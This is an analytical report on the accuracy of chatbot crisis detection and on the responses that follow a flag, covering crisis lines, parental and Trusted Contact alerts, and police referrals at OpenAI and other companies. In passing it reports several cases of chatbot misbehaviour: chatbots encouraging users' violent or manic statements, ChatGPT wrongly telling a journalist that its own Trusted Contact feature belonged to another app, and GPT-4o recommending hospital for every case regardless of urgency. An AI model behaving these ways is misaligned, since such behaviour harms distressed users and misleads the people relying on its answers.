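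Franklin and Ribeiro hoped that machine learning would succeed by combining hundreds of factors, and pointed to a model they said was about 90% accurate. Later reviews have been less encouraging. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), by Belsher and colleagues, simulated what would happen if health systems used such models. According to a summary by SMI Adviser, which advises clinicians on serious mental illness, for most models fewer than 1% of the people flagged would go on to die by suicide.

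*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* shows how a good model can still produce mostly false alarms. The model used health records and depression questionnaires, and its AUC for suicide deaths after an outpatient visit was 0.86. The 5% of mental-health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the later suicides. Patients in that top 5% had roughly ten times the average risk, but the average risk is so low that only 0.26% of them, or about one in 385, died by suicide within 90 days.

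A more recent review, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed people over time, the models identified 45% of suicides with a specificity of 95%. At the average base rate in those studies, 0.7% a year, their precision was 6%. Older risk scales and questionnaires had done about as well, with a precision of 5.5% in an earlier pooled analysis.

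Spittal and colleagues then calculated what a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best they had found, would achieve in different groups over one year:

| Outcome | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
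| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Among users of a general-purpose chatbot, who are closest to the general population, even a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would give a precision of only about 9%. Precision would also be lower over the shorter periods when a warning is most useful. For self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital, the base rate is 6.5% over a year but 2.1% over four weeks, so a model with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a precision of 58% over the year and 30% over the four weeks.

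The review also shows that a test's design can inflate a model's measured performance. For predicting self-harm, the pooled AUC was 0.93 and sensitivity was 82% in studies that compared people who had harmed themselves with a separately chosen group who had not. In studies that followed everyone in a group, the AUC was 0.80 and sensitivity was 46%. A company that tests its classifier on a hand-picked set of clear crises and ordinary chats is making the kind of comparison that inflates performance.

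Spittal and colleagues say the models are good at identifying people who will not harm themselves, since about 99% of those rated low-risk for suicide did not die by suicide. But that figure mostly reflects how rare suicide is. In a population where 0.7% of people die by suicide, rating everyone low-risk would be right 99.3% of the time.

### A more optimistic review

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, argue that pessimism about suicide prediction isn't based on evidence. They reviewed 167 models. Among those tested on new data, the median AUC was 0.81, similar to models doctors use for heart disease. They identified five that did well in such tests, both at ranking people by risk and at estimating how high that risk was.

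The evidence behind this is weak in places. Researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new data. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every study that developed a model, and 27 of the 29 tests on new data, at high risk of bias. The model that Franklin and Ribeiro had praised gave badly wrong probabilities in two tests elsewhere, although readjusting it improved them in one.

The two 2025 reviews disagree more about how accurate a model must be to be useful than about how accurate the models are. A model with an AUC of 0.81 can have a precision of 6%. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that clinicians already ration scarce care using their own judgement of risk, so a model needs only to improve on that. One of the five models, OxMIS, estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with severe mental illness, so it has not made a mistake if it gives someone a 2% risk and that person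 survives. In two separate tests, its estimates were close to the observed rates, and in one of them it put only 1.3% of people above a 5% risk.

A clinician who will see the patient again next week can use a 2% estimate as one consideration among many. A chatbot company has no scheduled follow-up with the user, and an automatic system must use the estimate to decide what to do now.

Almost none of this research used conversations. A chat message like "I am on my way to the bridge now" is probably much stronger evidence than anything in a health record, such as a hospital admission last year, but nobody has measured how much stronger. But the studies of health records had data on who died, which the chat studies lack.

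### Checking a flag before acting on it

Having a person or an automated system check each flag can reduce false alarms. Suppose a reviewer checks the 11,335 flags per million users from the classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, confirming 80% of the true cases and rejecting 90% of the false alarms. That leaves 1,080 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Precision rises from 12% to 52%, but the share of true cases found falls from 90% to 72%.

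Human review works only if the reviewer can recognise the classifier's mistakes. The false alarms are the non-crisis messages that looked most like a crisis, so the same text may also mislead a person. If the reviewer rejected only 60% of the false alarms, the precision would be 21%. A reviewer who can see more, such as earlier chats or the user's answer to a direct question, is more likely to catch them.

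Human review would also require many people. For a billion weekly users, the classifier with 99% specificity would produce about 11 million flags a week. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would be full-time work for about 23,600 people, and still about 4,900 at 99.9% specificity. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up.

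An LLM could do the reviewing much more cheaply, but LLMs have done badly on the kind of cases left for review. Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of chatbots and suicide. The chatbots broadly agreed with clinicians about very low and very high risk but failed to distinguish the levels in between. In one of those studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran it assessed, however urgent the case. A reviewer that confirms every flag would not remove any false alarms. The 11 studies date from 2021 to 2025, so current models might do better.

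Spittal and colleagues reject this kind of two-stage screening for health records. A reviewer can remove false alarms but can't find anyone the classifier missed, and the models they studied missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died. They judged that the models fully met one of 12 standard criteria for a medical screening programme and partly met another. The criteria include having an accurate test and showing that the benefits outweigh the harms.

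A company could loosen the classifier's cut-off so that it misses fewer people, and rely on the reviewer to dismiss the false alarms. That would multiply the number of flags, and most of the extra ones would be false.

### Waiting for more evidence

Instead of using a reviewer, a company could require several flags over time. Suppose it acts only on users whom the classifier flags in two consecutive weeks, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity each week. If errors were independent, about one well user in a million would be flagged twice, and nearly every decision to act would be correct. If half of the well users flagged in one week were flagged again in the next, precision would be about 71%, compared with 57% for a single flag. If all of them were flagged again, precision would be 55%, slightly lower than for a single flag, because the rule would miss some true cases without removing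 any false alarms. The rule is therefore least useful for the novelist, whose messages are alarming every week.

Waiting also delays help. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on OpenAI's system for alerting parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alerts arrived. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work, because linking accounts can take hours and most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. The testers' organisation, Common Sense Media, said that some of the accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work.

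The results fit a system that waits for evidence to build up, but OpenAI hasn't said that its system does this, and a delay in linking could explain some of them. A system that waited for weeks would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would also miss a teenager whose crisis lasted two days.

### Helping people who would not have died

Much of the pessimism about suicide prediction might not apply to a chatbot company. Someone who writes that they want to die is suffering, and a kind reply might help them whether or not they would otherwise have attempted suicide. If a flag is meant to find people in distress, flagging a distressed person who survives is not a false alarm.

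Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm be assessed for their needs and offered effective care, without staff first ranking them by risk. They say that talking therapies, brief follow-up contact and safety planning have all reduced repeated self-harm, and that none of them requires predicting risk.

The argument is strong, but it is easier to apply in a hospital, where staff know that the patient has harmed themselves and has come in for treatment. A chatbot company that gives up on predicting deaths still has to infer from text that a user is in distress. It therefore faces the false alarms in the table for a million users, where 57% of flags were correct even with a specificity of 99.9%.

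A flag with low precision can still be useful. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation of how accurate a suicide-risk test must be for treatment to be worth its cost. At 95% specificity, contacting and following up the people it identified could be cost-effective even if the test caught only 17% of cases. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the test had to catch at least 36%. But a test that catches 17% of cases misses five in six people who might have benefited, and the simulation assumed that the health service could deliver the care.

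A chatbot can respond to everyone who mentions suicide without first deciding who is at risk. The classifier then only has to recognise the subject, which is far more common than suicidal planning and easier to identify from the text. A novelist writing about suicide would be asked about her chapter, and so would someone who was only pretending to write one.

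## What deployed systems do with a flag

OpenAI has published more than its competitors about what happens after a flag. The mildest response is a crisis-line number, such as 988 in the United States, which ChatGPT is trained to offer anyone who expresses suicidal intent. OpenAI tells users that they needn't be in immediate danger to contact a crisis line. The table lists the main responses that the company described between August 2025 and October 2026:

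| Response | What triggers it | Does a person review it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line number | Suicidal intent | No |
| Switch to a reasoning model | Signs of acute distress | No |
| Message to a parent | Serious self-harm concern on a linked teenager's account, or a ban for violence | Yes |
| Message to a Trusted Contact | Serious self-harm concern about an adult who has named a contact | Yes |
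| Ending the chat (announced in October 2026) | Fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | Apparently not |
| Referral to the police | Imminent and credible risk to other people | Yes |

These are OpenAI's own descriptions, and outsiders can check very little of them. The company doesn't seem to have published the sensitivity or precision of any of the detectors.

### Detection and changed replies

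OpenAI scans conversations with tools that include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and software that recognises copies of known files, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff then review what the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. This gives them far more context than Moore's raters, who saw only three earlier messages. But OpenAI does not describe reviewers asking the user questions, which is a clinician's main advantage.

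A flag can also move a conversation to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and, the company said, apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Switching a user by mistake does little harm, since a novelist asking about her chapter would still get an answer, but a distressed person whom the system misses stays with the ordinary model.

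OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that harmful ChatGPT replies had sometimes got through because a classifier underestimated their severity. It also said that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly offer a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer it should have refused.

In another of its examples, which concerns mania, someone who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The model might not recognise the danger, or might treat the claim as play and encourage it by asking questions about it. OpenAI planned to train the model to explain the risks of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. That reply is sensible whether the person is manic, joking or overtired, so the model doesn't have to determine which.

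The measures for violence are stricter. In October 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat automatically when someone seemed fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause the account if this kept happening, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI did not define the warning signs and said it was still working out how to recognise them reliably. A thriller writer could presumably trigger the measure too, and would lose the conversation that made the fictional context clear.

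### Signs spread over several conversations

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't connect a goodbye letter on Tuesday with a job loss mentioned on Monday. To address this, OpenAI announced safety summaries in May 2026. These are short factual notes, written by a model trained for the task, about details from earlier conversations that might matter to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a later conversation.

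Mental-health experts advised on when the system should create a summary, how much earlier context to include, and how long to keep using the summary. OpenAI has not published the resulting rules. The retention period matters for suicide risk because a summary that expires after a day would miss a crisis that builds over two weeks, while one that lasts for months could make an ordinary question look alarming long after the person has recovered.

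OpenAI tested the summaries on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe reply. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In long single conversations, where the model also benefited from new training, the gains were 50% and 16%.

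OpenAI did not publish the rates of safe replies before the update. If a 39% improvement means 1.39 times as many safe replies, the rate could have risen from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%. On that reading, since the new rate can't exceed 100%, the old model failed at least 28% of the self-harm tests and 34% of the harm-to-others tests, although OpenAI had chosen difficult cases.

These results measure the model's replies, not whether anybody was in danger. The conversations were designed to signal risk and the intended reply was always the cautious one, so a model that became more cautious with everybody would also have scored better. OpenAI checked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. But few everyday chats come from people who write about suicide professionally or are grieving, and OpenAI did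 not report how the summaries affected those users.

OpenAI also had the notes rated, in more than 4,000 evaluations. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.93 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that two-thirds of the notes had a slight flaw and the rest were perfect, or that one note in six was completely wrong and the others perfect. OpenAI didn't publish the spread of scores or say who did the rating.

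An accurate note can also mislead. "User asked what people write in goodbye letters" would be factual but would omit that the question was for chapter twelve. If the same user later asked how to schedule an email, ChatGPT would have the alarming question without the explanation. Summaries could help most with people whose warning signs are scattered across conversations, but they could also repeat a false alarm in conversations that would otherwise have raised none.

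### Messages to parents

A parent can receive alerts after linking their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the system looks for signs of serious self-harm concerns, and a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether the teenager seems to be in acute distress. Since July 2026, parents have also received a message if OpenAI bans the teenager's account for conversations about violence. The alerts are on by default, but either person can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent is told if the teenager does so.

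When OpenAI introduced its parental alerts, it said it would rather alert some parents unnecessarily than miss a real emergency (HLTH, 2025), which implies a low threshold. Yet when Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicide openly on linked accounts, no alerts arrived, for reasons that OpenAI and the testers dispute. Without figures for false alarms or missed emergencies, parents can't tell how much the absence of an alert should reassure them.

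Parents never see the conversation, only the kind of concern and some advice about support. They can't check whether the reviewers misread the conversation, but they can ask their child, look at how the child is eating and sleeping, and call a doctor. Even a doubtful flag might therefore lead to better evidence than OpenAI has. This depends on the parent being a safe person to tell, and the help page does not describe an exception for cases such as a teenager whose distress is about a violent father.

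The system also depends on predicting age. OpenAI puts users it predicts are under 18 into a more restricted version of ChatGPT, and an adult placed there by mistake can prove their age through an outside verification company. OpenAI has not published how often the prediction is wrong. The system generates no alerts for a teenager whose parent never links an account.

### Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI launched a similar feature for adults, but users choose who will hear about them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user nominates one other adult in the settings, who has a week to accept. Either of them can end the arrangement later.

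If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small, specially trained team then aims to review the case in under an hour. If they think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, by text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to talk about it. It contains no details from the chat.

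Whether an hour is realistic depends on how many people use the feature. Roughly 1.5 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. If 1% of them had named a contact, reviewers would get 15,000 cases a week, or about 90 an hour around the clock, before counting false flags. At five minutes per case, that would require seven or eight people on duty at all times, which is feasible. At 20% uptake, it would require about 150 people on duty and probably more than 600 on the payroll.

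Few people may know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the journalist, her editor and several other users they asked had never been told about it. A colleague created a new account and saw no mention of it during set-up. When the journalist asked the chatbot about the feature, it replied that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after she corrected it. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. She described adoption as "good" but gave no numbers.

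A correct flag can still reach nobody if the user hasn't named a contact, and the people who name one probably need it least. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, told NPR that members of her peer support groups, who already talk to other people about suicide, had asked for something like this to set up while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, said that people who have never told anyone may be more reluctant, since many seriously suicidal people believe they are a burden to others.

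Within its limits, the design compensates well for weak transcript evidence, because the contact knows the user and can phone them. The novelist's sister could find out in a minute that the letter belongs to a character, and the main harm would be an awkward call. OpenAI warns that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. It has published no data on how often contacts found that something was wrong. Such data would be the most useful measure of the reviewers' accuracy, and perhaps the easiest to collect, since the company could ask the contacts.

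### Referrals to the police

OpenAI refers users to the police only over danger to other people. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. Axios reported the following week that ChatGPT had not alerted anyone about a 29-year-old who asked it for help with her suicide note, although a human therapist would have been required to report the danger. OpenAI has considered one exception. It said in *Introducing parental controls* that it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager whose life was in imminent danger if it couldn't reach a parent. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人*, a Chinese account from August 2026, still said that OpenAI doesn't report self-harm.

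Predicting violence is different from detecting mental illness, and most people with a mental illness are not violent. But a referral depends on the same kind of inference, from a person's words to what they will do, and the reported cases show how it works in practice.

The most serious known miss was in Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's automated system had detected her account in June 2025, and reviewers had read it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained this in a letter to a Canadian minister. She added that OpenAI discovered the killer's second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, only after the police named her. DW reports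 that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

In June 2025, the system detected the conversation and a person reviewed it, but the judgement of risk was wrong. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for referring an account, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred this account under the new rules. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts would have met the relaxed criteria in 2025, or how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. Without those numbers, this one case, terrible as it was, can't show where the threshold should be.

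In a Florida case, OpenAI did report a user to the FBI. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, started writing to ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026 and by the end of the month was describing plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. The county sheriff's office arrested him in May. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today, says that he pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking. He received eight years' probation and avoided both prison and a felony conviction.

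The police visited the woman, who described him as erratic, jealous and controlling, and detectives compared the chat log with threatening texts he had sent her. Her evidence gave police an independent check that OpenAI's reviewers did not have. It supported what the log suggested about his state of mind, but nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

The outside evidence is less clear in a Brazilian case. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly described plans to attack officers and kill his eight-year-old son in messages to ChatGPT over two months. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. A court released him after 54 days with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that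 investigators received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Experts raised the same concern with the BBC, saying that investigators need the full context of such conversations (Diniz, 2026, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*).

The police in Florida also had only Zhou's side. A deputy who read it thought it showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, and the messages were explicit enough that the chatbot's replies may not have mattered. In less explicit cases, they could matter a lot. The perpetual-motion claim in Moore's codebook was recognisable as fiction only from the message before it, which a log without the chatbot's messages would omit. Such a log would also hide how far the chatbot had encouraged the user. Leaving out the replies can limit how much private information the police receive, but it also removes evidence of what the user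 meant.

Anthropic also reported a Florida woman to the police after she told Claude about violent ideas, and she now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two police referrals by the company within six weeks, one over alleged threats to its chief executive, and found no published threshold for making either one.

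OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about one for every five million weekly users. It linked to reports of the Brazilian case and a Florida cyberstalking case as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no figure for earlier quarters and no count of arrests. It also didn't say how many of the referrals turned out to be harmless, which can't be worked out from two successful examples. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, with "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing error rates.

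OpenAI already publishes how often governments ask it for information. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 28 emergency requests and 146 requests for the content of conversations between January and June 2026. These requests come from investigators who already have some reason to suspect a person, whereas a referral starts from the text of a chat.

### Other companies

Anthropic has published scores for how well Claude replies to people at risk, but apparently none for how often the classifier behind its crisis banner is right.

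Character.AI said in October 2024 that it had added a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline when they typed certain phrases about self-harm. A phrase list catches explicit statements but misses most indirect ones, and on an app built for role-play it must often be triggered by lines that users write in character. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, before OpenAI did. Google and Meta also show crisis resources in their chatbots. None of these three companies seems to have published how accurate its detection is.

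### What the law requires

US law lets a company report a user but generally doesn't require it to. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give the authorities the content of messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. As 虎嗅网 notes, the Act sets no specific safety standard. A provider can meet the good-faith test even if its belief is wrong. The Act covers danger to "any person", including the user, so OpenAI's practice of not reporting self-harm is its own choice rather than a legal requirement.

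New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer those users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both laws define companions by their ability to sustain something like a relationship, so it is debatable whether they cover general-purpose assistants.

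Under both laws, a company's duty depends on what the user expresses, which is the easiest of the inferences to get right. Neither law requires the company to establish that the user is really suicidal, predict what they will do, or contact a relative or the police. A company can therefore comply by showing a hotline number to everyone who writes about wanting to die, including people writing about a fictional character who does. That suits the evidence, because showing a number takes little effort and the laws don't require a finer judgement than raters can make.

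Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity, specificity or precision, and no other statute on chatbots seems to. SB 243 comes closest, requiring operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," which it doesn't define. The Columbia questions are an obvious candidate, but the evidence for them comes from people answering them, so it doesn't validate a classifier that guesses the answers from a chat.

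From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have shown and their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators do not have to report how many of those referrals went to people who were not suicidal, or estimate how many suicidal users got none. An operator with an oversensitive detector could therefore report the same number as one with many suicidal users, and the state could not tell them apart.

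## How sure a system should be before it acts

Mistakenly messaging someone's mother or calling the police does more harm than mistakenly showing a crisis-line number, so those actions should require stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on how the benefit of acting correctly compares with the harm of acting by mistake.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting when it is right, and C the cost of acting when it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting does more good than harm if

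p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so C can be set to 1. If showing a crisis-line number to someone who is planning suicide does 100 times as much good as showing it to anyone else does harm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A message to a relative might do only four times as much good when it is right as harm when it is wrong, because a mistaken message reveals something private and may strain a relationship. The threshold would then be 1/5, or 20%. Both ratios are assumptions chosen to illustrate the rule.

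In the example of a million users, about 12% of the flags from a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity were correct. Human review raised that to about 52%. Each row of the table counts value in units of one mistake of its own kind:

| Response | Assumed B | Assumed C | Threshold | Net value of 100 flags, 12 correct | Net value of 100 flags, 52 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line number | 100 | 1 | 1% | +1,112 | +5,152 |
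| Message to a relative | 4 | 1 | 20% | −40 | +160 |

A single flag from that classifier therefore justifies showing the number but not sending the message. The low base rate makes the threshold for sending the message hard to reach. If 0.15% of users are planning suicide, a flag has to multiply the odds that a user is planning suicide by about 7 to justify showing the number and by about 166 to justify sending the message. This classifier's flags multiply those odds by 90.

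These thresholds depend on the assumed values. If the crisis line number did five times as much good as harm instead of 100 times, its threshold would be 17% and the same flag would no longer justify showing it. B is the average benefit to everyone the system correctly flags, so if the number helps only one in 50 of them, B is a fiftieth of the benefit to that person. If an intervention harms the people in crisis who receive it, B is negative and no degree of certainty justifies it.

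The rule also needs a real probability, but a classifier's score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of flags with that score are correct. A company can learn the actual percentage only by checking those flags against an independent reference standard.

### Do crisis-line numbers change what people do?

Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that many social media platforms automatically show hotlines to people who search or post about suicide, but that little research has examined whether young people use these hotlines.

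The most useful trial took place on Koko, an anonymous peer-support app used mostly by teenagers and young adults. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) followed 39,450 people who joined in 2017. Software flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a crisis, and human moderators decided the less certain cases. Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. The app had randomly assigned about half of them to an extra step, which asked how likely they were to use the list. Those who said "not likely" could read short answers to common worries.

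The follow-up came a median of 11 hours later, and only 41% replied. Among those who did, 48.9% of the group with the extra step said they had used a crisis service, against 39.8% of the group without it. If nobody who failed to reply used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%.

So a few sentences of reassurance probably persuaded some people to use a helpline. The trial can't show what the list itself achieved, because every group received it. The study measured self-reported use of services rather than whether anyone was safer, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko. For a bare crisis-line number, B remains unknown, although C is probably small.

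C may grow with repetition. Sehgal and colleagues warn that people may dismiss prompts that appear whenever they mention health. They suggest showing one only when someone discloses much more than they usually do, so the novelist would not get a hotline number every week.

### Changing the chatbot's replies

Changing the chatbot's reply can prevent harm that its ordinary reply would cause. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them. Replacing such a reply has some value, and does very little harm if the user was only joking.

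Evidence that better replies improve people's lives is thin. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, in which 3% said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and the reviewers rated its risk of bias as high. They also report that none of 29 commercial chatbot agents met the criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis.

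### Telling someone they may be psychotic

No study seems to have tested what happens when a chatbot wrongly suggests to someone that they are psychotic. Research on labels and stigma gives some reason to expect harm. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that recommends a level of support instead of naming a disorder, partly because early labels may add to stigma and put people off seeking help.

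A label can also damage someone's credibility. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that stigma about psychosis leads some police officers to see people as more dangerous or less believable. C could be very large for a woman whose stalker is already telling people she is deluded.

Suggesting to someone that they may be psychotic or manic might not do much good even when it is correct, since a person with a fixed belief may reject it. If the benefit of a correct suggestion equaled the harm of a wrong one, a system should make the suggestion only when it is at least 50% likely to be right. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would fall short of that, because only about 39% of its flags for psychosis or mania would be correct. A chatbot can avoid the problem by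 not naming a condition and instead asking, for instance, how much the person has slept this week.

### Relatives, police and hospitals

No company has published what relatives found after receiving its messages, so how often these messages help is unknown. In a study of 605 people who had recently attempted suicide, those who got a telephone call a month later were less likely to try again over 13 months. This is only a distant comparison, because the researchers knew that everyone in the study had attempted suicide, and a planned call differs from an alarming email to a relative.

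Sending the police can lead to care. *Role of the police in linking individuals experiencing mental health crises* examined how officers dealt with 321 people. They handled about half of the cases themselves, for example by calming the person or phoning a relative. They contacted mental-health services in 27%, contacted another care service in 10%, and took 14% to a crisis centre at the police station. The figures don't show how these people would have fared if the police had stayed away.

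Police visits can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Britain's College of Policing describes feedback that police attendance had made some people more distressed. Under a policy called Right Care, Right Person, British forces now pass many welfare calls to other services but still attend when someone's life is at risk.

In the United States a few visits end in a shooting. Ward and colleagues identified 2,454 people whom police shot and injured or killed between 2015 and 2020 in encounters involving mental illness or substance use. In 563 of these, police were responding to a suicidal or behavioural-health crisis, and in another 91 to a request for a wellbeing check. Most of the 2,454 had threatened other people, but 10% had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour. Clinicians or other non-police responders were present at 1% of the shootings.

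Those two kinds of call account for about 109 shootings a year. The study didn't include a count of all the visits that ended peacefully, so the risk per visit is unknown. It would be about one in 9,000 if there were a million such visits a year, and about one in 900 if there were 100,000. Medical Xpress (2024) reports a Johns Hopkins University finding that wellbeing checks were 74% more likely to be associated with a fatal injury than responses to shots already fired. That comparison covers only incidents in which police shot someone, so it doesn't show that wellbeing checks are more dangerous overall.

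American crisis lines treat emergency services as a last resort. The 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that contact with them can be traumatic and dangerous, and recommends safety planning, mobile crisis teams or help from loved ones where possible. It keeps emergency services as an option for people who can't or won't consent. About 1% of callers get an involuntary rescue, according to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*. MD Psych Foundation's *Data Suggest Only 1% Of People Who Call 988* notes that this figure comes from around 2 million calls to a fraction of the local centres.

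A police visit may lead to involuntary hospital treatment, and there is better evidence about the effects of that treatment. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) estimates its effects on emergency patients in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would send home. Patients see one doctor or another more or less by chance, so the paper can compare the patients of doctors who hospitalise more readily with those of doctors who do so less readily. Hospitalisation raised the probability of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and the probability of facing a violent-crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Lost work and housing seem to explain part of the harm.

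The results are preliminary, come from one county, and do not cover patients whom every doctor would admit, who may well benefit. But doctors are quite likely to disagree about whether to admit a person sent to hospital because of an ambiguous chat. For such people B may be negative, and if it is, a more accurate classifier would not make the intervention worthwhile.

### When people expect to be reported

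An intrusive policy also harms some people it never flags, because they stop saying things that might trigger a report. The evidence for this comes mainly from people's reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts from clinicians.

*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two large online samples. Of those who had experienced suicidality, 37.8% in one sample and 37.0% in the other had not told their clinician. Embarrassment was the most common reason people gave for hiding suicidality, abuse, depression or sexual assault, and no reporting policy would remove it.

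Fear of consequences is also common. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts. Of these, 70% mentioned practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a study of young people, 133 participants (25.9%) said they stayed silent because they doubted the professional would keep it confidential, which was the most common reason. A student in the focus groups for *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor because they were unsure about the state's reporting laws. In the TikTok posts analysed in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, some people regretted having been honest because they ended up in hospital.

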